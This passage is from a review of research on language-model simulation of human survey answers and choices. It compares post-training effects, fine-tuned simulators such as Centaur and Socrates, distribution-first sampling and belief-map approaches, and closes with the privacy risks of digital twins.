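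Sharpening alone could produce a worse fit. In the bypass example, raising the probability of "support" from 60% to 92% increases the average loss from 0.67 to 1.06, although "support" is still the most likely answer. Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring accuracy, the share of people's responses that match the model's most likely choice. If post-training had only made the models more certain, their most likely choices, and therefore their accuracy, would have stayed the same. But accuracy also fell on the experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must have changed some models' most likely answers.

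Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, including bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. The base model's predictions correlated more closely with people's decisions than the post-trained model's did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly or emotionally, didn't remove this advantage.

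In games with only one round, however, the post-trained models made the better prediction about four times as often as the base models, and in simple choices between lotteries about twice as often. Their predictions for the one-round games were also closer to the textbook solution, which in these games is a fairly good guide to what people do. Over several rounds, people retaliate and return favours. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people should act. This improves predictions when people behave as the textbook recommends and worsens them otherwise.

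### Consensus and disagreement

The effect of post-training also depends on how much people agree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral judgements, economic choices and other responses. Models had to predict what share of a group chose each option. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same share.

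Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed on them. Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores on the most divided questions. Across the groups, the correlation between disagreement and improvement was −0.94.

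The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means people are evenly divided. For a question with two options, this is a split of roughly 75/25. The 60/40 split over the bypass has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where tuning tends to hurt.

According to a statistical analysis, instruction tuning lowered the average SimBench score by 1.74 points by making predictions less varied, but raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, probably because tuned models follow instructions better. Tuning therefore helped overall, and the highest scores all came from post-trained models.

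This comparison reflects differences in measurement as well as training, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. The tuned models' written percentages were much more accurate than their token probabilities. A researcher who instead asks a tuned model for one answer per persona would probably lose more variety than these results suggest.

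In SimBench, even the best models often did worse than a baseline that assumes every answer is equally common when predicting responses to questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism (the willingness to manipulate others). Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training may prevent models from simulating people whose views it discourages.

SimBench and Psych-201 set different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether post-training helps. SimBench describes a group and asks a single question, so understanding the request matters a lot. Psych-201 provides a long record of what one person has done, which a base model can simply continue. In the games that Shapira and colleagues studied, post-trained models did better in the opening round but lost their advantage as the history grew, which fits this explanation.

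### Personal details and earlier answers

Post-training does not appear to be the only obstacle to simulating individuals, because base models also improve little when given information about the person. Binz and colleagues tested this by adding a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. The effect on predictions ranged from a slight worsening (d = −0.02) to a slight improvement (d = 0.02), and base models gained as little as instruction-tuned ones. The result was the same for experiments on development, in which people of different ages are known to behave differently.

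Post-training therefore can't be the only cause. But this was a hard test for personas, because the transcript already contained the person's earlier choices in the same task, and someone's age may add little to a record of their last 50 gambles. The result shows that this kind of description adds almost nothing to a record of behaviour, not that models can't use information about individuals.

Sorensen and colleagues studied how well models use a person's record. In one test, they gave a model up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had it predict the next one.

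| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

The instruction-tuned models chose the person's actual answer almost as often as the base models did, but two of them were far too confident. Before tuning, Gemma typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 22% (a loss of 1.50). After tuning, the probability was below 2%. Tuning changed the models' top-ranked answers only slightly, so most of the damage in this test came from sharpening.

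The pattern extended to other tasks that required a model to adapt to examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in 7. Two of those improvements were in predicting which chatbot replies a particular person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. Tuning didn't reduce accuracy in this way on ordinary tests of knowledge and skill. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models such strong default answers that examples can't override them.

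### Variety within and between people

A simulated population can also look varied without containing different individuals. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, distinguish variety from individual differences using an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word, and later chose again. If everyone had the same vague idea of the colour of "obligation", one person's two choices would differ as much as the choices of two different people, but they would be closer together than that if each person had a settled idea of their own.

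Murthy and colleagues measured the difference between these two kinds of variation over 199 words. This difference was 15.82 for people, and no model came close. They tested small models in pairs, one with preference training and one without, and simulated 150 people with each model. Preference training lowered the score by about half a point on average, a small drop compared with the human score. Most of the models without preference training had already undergone instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't capture the full effect of post-training.

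Personas with a race, gender, home town, age and job increased the variety of the models' answers less than unrelated passages or scrambled words did. Anything that disturbs the prompt can make a model's answers differ, so greater variety isn't evidence that the personas are working. In another task, people judged how similar animals or politicians were. Ideas of politicians varied more from person to person than ideas of animals did, but the models generally didn't reproduce this difference.

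### The "average persona"

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* traces the lack of variety to pretraining, arguing that predicting text rewards mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones, which creates an "average persona". Of the 21 simulation studies it reviews, 14 compared their results with human data, and nine of those checked the variance. Most of the nine found less variety than among people.

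The pretraining objective doesn't itself favour the typical answer. An ideal base model would give a minority answer exactly its share in the training data, because that minimises the loss. Real base models can still misrepresent how common an answer is among people, because the data contains fewer examples of rare answers and because what people write isn't a representative sample of what they think. Pretraining also leaves some lasting preferences for one answer to a question that has several valid ones. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that in Olmo-3, most of the preferences that persisted when the question was reworded were already present after pretraining, while those that depended on the wording grew at every later stage.

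"Average" is also a misleading word for the result. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* describes a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. People's guesses cluster at 33, 50 and 66, with many others in between. GPT-4 reproduced the three peaks but guessed the numbers between them much less often than people did. It gave the popular answers too often, whereas an average person would have guessed a single number somewhere in the middle. After post-training, the favoured answer may not be the popular one, as in the games with several rounds and the questionnaires on conspiracy beliefs.

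The evidence fits a combination of causes better than a single average persona. Base models already have too little variety, post-training removes more of it and moves some answers towards what people approve of, and a thin persona leaves out what distinguishes one person from another. Reversing the effects of post-training would mainly help researchers who simulate populations. In the bypass example, it would restore the 60/40 split among the town's women, but an answer drawn at random from that split would match a particular woman's view only 52% of the time, while always answering "support" would match it 60% of the time.

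## Attempts to bring models closer to one person

Researchers have tried to get models to reproduce splits like the 60/40 one over the bypass by training them on real people's answers, asking them to state the split directly, or describing each person's relevant beliefs to them. The first two methods have brought simulated populations closer to real ones. There is much less evidence that any of the three helps a model tell individuals apart on questions they haven't answered before.

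### Centaur and the psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by continuing to train Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The training resembles pretraining, except that they computed the loss only on the tokens that record a human choice, so the model learns what people do and not how to write the instructions. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

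For the first test, they held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur read each person's session up to a given choice and predicted that choice with an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. At these losses, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, and Llama 56%. Cognitive models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments had an average loss of 0.56.

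Centaur also did better on experiments it had never seen. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, and the loss fell from 0.63 to 0.51. Another tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, and the loss fell from 1.92 to 1.65. In the later Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues measured Centaur's average gain on new tasks at d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This effect is modest, but about twice as large as the harm from instruction tuning or reasoning training in the same study. Post-training on human behaviour can therefore make a model's behaviour more human.

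Centaur's simulated people also differ from one another in realistic ways. In a task that psychologists use to study learning, some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, some plan ahead, and others mix the two. When Centaur did the task on its own, its runs covered the same range of strategies, which is evidence of distributional fidelity.

The evidence on individuals is harder to interpret. Centaur's input includes a person's earlier choices in the same session, so its lower loss could come from better use of those choices, or only from better predictions of how people in general behave in such tasks. The published scores don't separate the two. When Peng and colleagues gave Centaur survey-based personas in their 19 studies, it did worse than GPT-4.1.

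### Socrates and the social science experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the SocSci210 dataset from a public archive of experiments on representative samples of Americans. It contains 2.9 million answers from 210 studies. Each training example gives a person's demographics, what they read, the question and their answer. The researchers trained two open-weight models, which they named Socrates, on 170 of the studies and kept the other 40 for testing.

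The two main training methods compared were supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it rewards the model for giving a high probability to the person's real answer. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers. If a conservative woman of 42 answered 6 to a question and another participant answered 3, training makes 6 more likely relative to 3 when the prompt describes the woman. This rewards the model for telling the two participants apart, as far as their demographics allow.

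The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the 40 new studies. Distance is how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. Resampling the human answers gives 0.125, which is roughly the best score one could expect.

| | Accuracy | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
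| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Preference optimisation | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Random answers | 61.2% | 0.203 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the distribution but made individual predictions less accurate. Kolluri and colleagues attribute this to the same trade-off that makes the item mean hard to beat, which is that realistic variation adds error when it doesn't match the right people.

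Training helped much more when the training data included part of the study being predicted. In another test, Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the experimental conditions and tested it on the rest. The distance from the human data fell from 0.219 to 0.063 when the training data included written explanations of the answers, which is lower than resampling the human data would give. With plain supervised fine-tuning, accuracy also rose, from 71.0% to 74.2%. A researcher who has tested some versions of a message could therefore use such a model to screen further versions.

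### What Socrates learned about individuals

Ahn and colleagues ran the Socrates models themselves and calculated de-meaned R², which excludes accuracy gained by predicting the average answer. They also tested GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained on these studies.

| Model | De-meaned R², 170 training studies | De-meaned R², 40 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised fine-tuning | 7.57% | 0.73% |
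| Socrates, preference optimisation | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

GPT-4o-mini did about equally well on both sets, so the new studies don't seem to be harder. The supervised model had apparently learned how demographics relate to answers to particular questions, and perhaps some of the answers themselves, since it had trained on the same participants. Almost none of this carried over to new studies. Even what it had learned about average answers was partly specific to the training questions, as its correlation with the item means fell from 0.905 to 0.496.

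With preference optimisation, performance dropped less on new studies but ended up about level with the untuned model's. Socrates was not trained from GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison can't show exactly how much training added. The personas contained only demographics, which limits what any model could learn about an individual. Kolluri and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more from the data, and both of their models are small by current standards.

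### How a twin can gain spread and lose the person

Two fine-tuned twins can be compared more directly with their untuned versions, which received rich personas and answered the same questions. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the Twin-2K-500 survey, then used it in the new studies. Toubia and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 500 personas and tested it within the survey.

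In the new studies, fine-tuning nearly eliminated under-dispersion, raising the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the other measures that Ahn and colleagues calculated got worse for both twins, which a check for under-dispersion alone would miss.

| | GPT-4.1, untuned | GPT-4.1, tuned | GPT-4.1 mini, untuned | GPT-4.1 mini, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
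| Correlation with human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (0–100 scale) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

The points in the first row are percentages of the variance in people's deviations. Leaving aside some detail, the calculation behind them is

signal recovered = (covariance of predictions and answers)² ÷ (variance of predictions × variance of answers)

The covariance measures how much the predictions and people's real answers vary together. If training adds variation unrelated to those answers, the covariance stays the same while the variance of the predictions grows, so the recovered signal falls.

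The published figures fit this explanation well. Raising the spread from 63% to 93% multiplies the variance of the predictions by (0.93 ÷ 0.63)², or 2.18. If none of the added variation matched real differences between people, the recovered signal would fall from 4.31 points to 4.31 ÷ 2.18, or 1.98; it actually fell to 1.71. This check is rough, because the spread is a median over questions and the signal is pooled across them, but it suggests that fine-tuning made the twins differ more from one another without making each twin more like the person it simulates.

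Ahn and colleagues compared both versions at temperature 0, so the extra variation didn't come from random sampling. The tuned twin may have become more sensitive to persona details that were irrelevant to the new questions. Its training rewarded it for using such details to answer one survey, where they could well have mattered.

The tuned twins' averages were also farther from the human averages, so their wider spread doesn't mean they matched the distribution of human answers.

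### Correcting the answers afterwards

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and train a small program to correct its answers. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask the model the same question several times, then give all the replies, the question and a description of the respondent to a small neural network. The network, trained on human data, uses these inputs to predict the person's answer.

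They keep every reply because the variation among them can be informative. In an artificial test where the right answer depended on how ambiguous the question was, a network given one reply had a mean squared error of 0.330. The error fell to 0.148 with the average of eight replies and to about 0.077 with all eight.

On real data, the correction reduced the error in predicting individuals by 24% on Twin-2K-500 and 27% on OpinionQA, a set of opinion polls, compared with the uncorrected model. But predicting the item mean, the average human answer to each question, can also beat the uncorrected model. A network trained on human answers could achieve much of the gain by moving the model's answers towards the right averages, so a comparison with the item mean is needed to show how much the network learned about individuals.

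### Asking for the whole distribution

Simulating a realistic population may not require simulating its members one at a time. GPT-4o could write down a 70/30 split correctly, even though it chose the same option every time when asked to draw from it. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) builds a method on this difference.

Özkan turned the World Values Survey records of 2,414 people in Turkey into character cards, each with demographics, values and a short description. In one condition, 40 characters each chose a reaction to a scenario, and Özkan pooled the choices. In the other, Özkan asked the model in a single request for the share of the population that would choose each reaction. This is called verbalised sampling, because the model puts the probabilities into words instead of producing one sample at a time.

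On average, the most popular reaction got 69% of the choices when the characters answered separately, but 36% when the model described the distribution of reactions. The characters' answers were most concentrated when one reaction was clearly the sensible one. The comparison doesn't show which procedure is closer to the truth.

Özkan compared the simulated answers with those from the real survey. Verbalised sampling raised the match with the human distribution by about 7 to 10 points out of 100 in three families of models. It also overcorrected the spread, from roughly half the human spread to between 1.26 and 1.37 times it. A further adjustment that kept the averages fixed reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human one. Raising the temperature did not change the spread, and adding invented backstories made both the match and the spread worse.

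### From a distribution to named characters

Verbalised sampling produces shares, not people. Özkan's method therefore assigns an answer to each character by combining the shares with the character's own inclinations:

probability of an answer ∝ character's inclination towards it × population's share

Suppose the model predicts that 50% of commuters would take the bus, 30% would drive and 20% would cycle. A character lives far from a bus stop and owns a car, so we double the weight on driving and halve the weight on cycling. The weights become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total of 1.2 gives probabilities of 42% for the bus, 50% for driving and 8% for cycling.

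The procedure needs one request to the language model per scenario, however many characters there are. But its only information about a particular character comes from the inclinations, and correct shares can't make up for poor inclinations. If six out of ten people support a proposal, all 210 ways of choosing six supporters give the correct distribution, but only one is right about every person.

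An election test shows how little information the inclinations may contain. Özkan removed party preference from the records and predicted a past Turkish election from people's values. The individual characters gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote instead of 42.6%. Supporters of two ideologically distinct parties had such similar values in the survey that no rule for assigning answers could have used their records to tell them apart.

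When asked for the distribution directly, the model gave one that differed from the official result by 5.1 percentage points, measured as the share of votes that would have to move for the two to match. That was closer than the respondents' own reports of how they voted, but the model had probably seen the result in its training data. In another test, an irrelevant change to the prompt moved the average simulated opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, while a relevant change moved it by 1.13. A shift in simulated opinion may therefore reflect the prompt's wording rather than the new circumstances it describes.

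Özkan does not claim to simulate particular people. The method improves distributional fidelity, at least on the survey questions tested, but does not change individual fidelity.

### Two supporters of the same cameras

Even a perfect record of people's views can leave out the information needed to predict how those views will change. Suppose Rosa and Theo each rate their city's surveillance cameras at 7 out of 10. Rosa supports them because she thinks they make the streets safer. Theo supports them because the city deletes the footage after two days, which reassures him that nobody can use it to track people.

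The city now proposes to keep the footage for a year so the police can investigate older crimes. The table splits each person's support into a common starting point of 5 and the contribution of each reason.

| | Starting point | Safety | Storage of footage | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, before | 5 | +2 | 0 | 7 |
| Rosa, after | 5 | +3 | 0 | 8 |
| Theo, before | 5 | 0 | +2 | 7 |
| Theo, after | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

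A twin given only the two supporters' ratings has to predict the same change for both. The best single prediction is their new average, 5.5, which is wrong by 2.5 points for each of them. A model of the population might correctly predict that one supporter will move to 8 and the other to 3, but not which one will do which. To predict both people correctly, a simulator needs information about why each of them supports the cameras.

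### Simulating thought

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, argue that simulators should represent such reasons explicitly. Several of them also worked on HugAgent, and this position paper sets out the theory behind it. They object that developers usually judge simulated people by whether their answers sound plausible. A language model can support a policy in one answer, oppose it in the next and justify both fluently, because no lasting belief connects them.

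One proposal is to give each simulated person a map of causes and effects, built from an interview. Each point on the map is a concept, such as privacy, and each arrow shows that the person thinks one thing raises or lowers another. Rosa's map links longer storage to more solved crimes, then to safer streets, then to support. Theo's map links it to a greater risk of misuse, then to opposition.

A simulated policy change sets one point on the map to a new value, and the program calculates the effects along the arrows. In the paper's example, a participant believes that people worry less about privacy when they know how the authorities use the footage. Making the system transparent lowers the probability of privacy concern on this person's map from 0.7 to 0.3, which lowers the probability of opposing surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. These numbers illustrate the method and don't come from an experiment.

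Li and colleagues call their standard reasoning fidelity. It requires that an observer can trace how the simulated person reached a view, that the view changes sensibly when circumstances do, and that pieces of reasoning carry over between topics. For example, if someone has explained their views on crowded neighbourhoods and public transport, a model should be able to predict what they would think of a plan for flats next to a station.

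The approach would also make false agreement easier to notice. Li and colleagues imagine a simulated town meeting on flood insurance in which farmers, planners and poor tenants all end up supporting the same subsidy for the sake of fairness and resilience. None of them mentions losing their home or their income from the land. With a map for each participant, an organiser could check whether anything in the tenants' beliefs leads to that conclusion.

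One objection is that people contradict themselves, so a coherent map would be less realistic than an incoherent chatbot. Li and colleagues reply that a simulator should reproduce how a person's contradictions develop, usually from causes such as conflicting values, rather than aim for perfect consistency.

Another objection is that people often make up their reasons after reaching a conclusion. Li and colleagues answer that even imperfect human explanations draw on memories, values and ideas about causes. This reply is less convincing, because a map built from an interview, like HugAgent's reason weights, depends on the reasons people report.

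The paper proposes a plan but reports no test results, so it hasn't yet improved fidelity at any level. Reusing a person's reasons across topics may not work well, because HugAgent found that an interview on one topic did little to help models predict a person's views on another. But those models received the interviews as text, and nobody has shown whether they would do better with explicit maps.

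### Learning beliefs from people's writing

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work out a person's state of mind before writing a reply in that person's name. The state has six parts: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. Given a news story about a wildfire, for example, the model might write "empathy toward victims" under emotion.

During training, a second language model compares each description with the person's real reply and scores how well they match. Scoring parts such as stance and emotion separately shows which ones the first model needs to correct. With a single overall score, a description with the right stance but the wrong emotion could score the same as one with the opposite mistake.

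Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on public comments, reviews, emails and chats from about 26,000 people, most of whom had a profile summarising up to 20 of their earlier replies. A language model judged how well each simulated reply matched the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, while the same small model scored 9.5 before training and 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning on people's replies. The fine-tuned version copied people's tone well but often took the opposite side.

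In a second test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated replies. HumanLM's reply was closest to the person's own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. This is some evidence that HumanLM matches individuals better, but a model could also do better by learning how most people react to such posts. Giving it another participant's profile would show how much of the gain depends on the person.

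The descriptions are also not an independent record of what people think, because the judge infers the state of mind from the reply. Training therefore rewards beliefs that a reader could find in the text. If Rosa and Theo both wrote "Glad we have the cameras" for different reasons, HumanLM would get no signal of the difference.

### A mixture of minds

Dahiya describes Anacreon, a commercial simulator, in *Mind the Gaps*. Instead of one model for everyone, it uses a "mixture of minds", with a separately trained version of Gemma 4 12B for each of 400 groups of people. The groups form in three steps:

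- Anacreon selects people who have written a lot in public and trains a program to recognise which texts have the same author.
- It assigns every other text to the person whose writing is most similar.
- It trains one version of the model on each of the resulting clusters.

Another language model extracts demographics, personality traits and answers to survey-style questions from the texts. Before predicting an answer, Anacreon writes a "chain-of-emotion", a short account of the feelings the question would provoke. Dahiya compares the beliefs in each cluster's texts to a network that supports predictions on nearby topics but becomes unreliable on more distant ones.

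Dahiya tested Anacreon on small merchants who take card payments in person. The typical cluster scored 0.775 for accuracy on questions with ordered answers and chose the right option on 67.9% of multiple-choice questions. Dahiya calls 0.775 the state of the art because the twins in Twin-2K-500 and the 19 studies scored lower, but these scores come from different questions and people. In the 19 studies, the item mean alone scored almost as high as Anacreon, and Dahiya reports no such baseline for the merchants.

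Anacreon's test questions make the score even harder to interpret. A language model wrote the questions from the merchants' texts and worked out the answers, about 90% of which were positive. To balance them, Dahiya included both a positive and a negative version of each question whose answer wasn't neutral. A simulator that always agreed with the positive version and disagreed with the negative one might correctly agree or disagree most of the time without any information about the merchant.

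Each version of the model learns from a cluster, so Anacreon can at best distinguish one kind of merchant from another. People who write alike can also have different reasons, so Rosa and Theo could end up in the same cluster. Dahiya didn't test whether the simulated merchants change their minds as real ones do, and left population-level fidelity for later work.

### Questions that separate Rosa from Theo

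In Twin-2K-500, a person's earlier answer to a question predicted their later answer to the same question far better than the twin did. But Ahn and colleagues point out that no earlier answer exists for a question the person has never faced. In the camera example, repeating the original question would not help either, because Rosa and Theo would both say 7 again.

A question works better if people with different reasons answer it differently. Suppose half of the people who rate the cameras at 7 think like Rosa and half like Theo. The city asks them whether the police should be able to look at old footage. If 80% of the Rosas say yes and 80% of the Theos say no, then someone who says no has an 80% chance of thinking like Theo. The best prediction of that person's support after the rule change drops from 5.5 to 4 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8).

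A second question could ask whether shops should delete customers' purchase records quickly. If it separates the two groups as well as the first, and the answers are otherwise unrelated, two answers that point to Theo raise the probability to 94%. Both questions help because they concern the reason that the new rule affects. A question about football might divide the city evenly without revealing anything about cameras, which may be why Kinzinger and Hartmann gained nothing by selecting the questions on which people varied most.

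The researcher therefore has to know roughly which changes the simulation will be used to predict. A council that plans to change how long it keeps footage can ask people about storage, but a company that builds twins for any future client can't anticipate every relevant reason. That is a reason to use open interviews, or to ask people a few new questions when a new topic comes up.

Records of how people responded to earlier changes would help too. If Theo's support fell when the city began to share footage with shops, that drop is a better guide to how he will react to longer storage than his age or job is. Centaur's training data includes such records, with each choice following what the same person did before. Collecting them for policy opinions would mean questioning the same people repeatedly over months or years.

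### The privacy cost

The answers that would most improve a twin are often ones people have reasons to keep private. Theo's answer "I support the cameras" reveals little about him, but his worry that someone could track him might reveal a past arrest, a violent former partner or his politics.

Researchers can limit what they collect. Wu and colleagues removed identifying details from their public data. Participants in their comparison agreed to the release of their texts, and the researchers told them to leave out personal information and write only about publicly known or fictional matters. Such rules protect participants, but they also exclude the experiences that explain why one person's view differs from another's.

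Removing names may not keep people anonymous when the data include a lot of their writing. Anacreon's first step trains a program to recognise texts by the same author, and such a program could also help link an anonymous account to a named one. Dahiya stresses that each model represents a cluster and that the system isn't meant to identify, track or manipulate individuals. The system still infers private traits from what people have published for other purposes. As a precedent, Dahiya cites a study of 58,000 volunteers in which Facebook likes alone distinguished Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time.

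The privacy risk would grow if simulators got better. A twin that could predict Theo's reaction to a rule he has never heard of would produce information about him that he never disclosed, without giving him a chance to refuse the question. A council could use the twin to find out that the new rule needs a safeguard, and a political campaign could use it to find the argument most likely to change his mind. Özkan's licence forbids using the released material for individual targeting or voter profiling, but it doesn't bind anyone who builds similar profiles from their own data.
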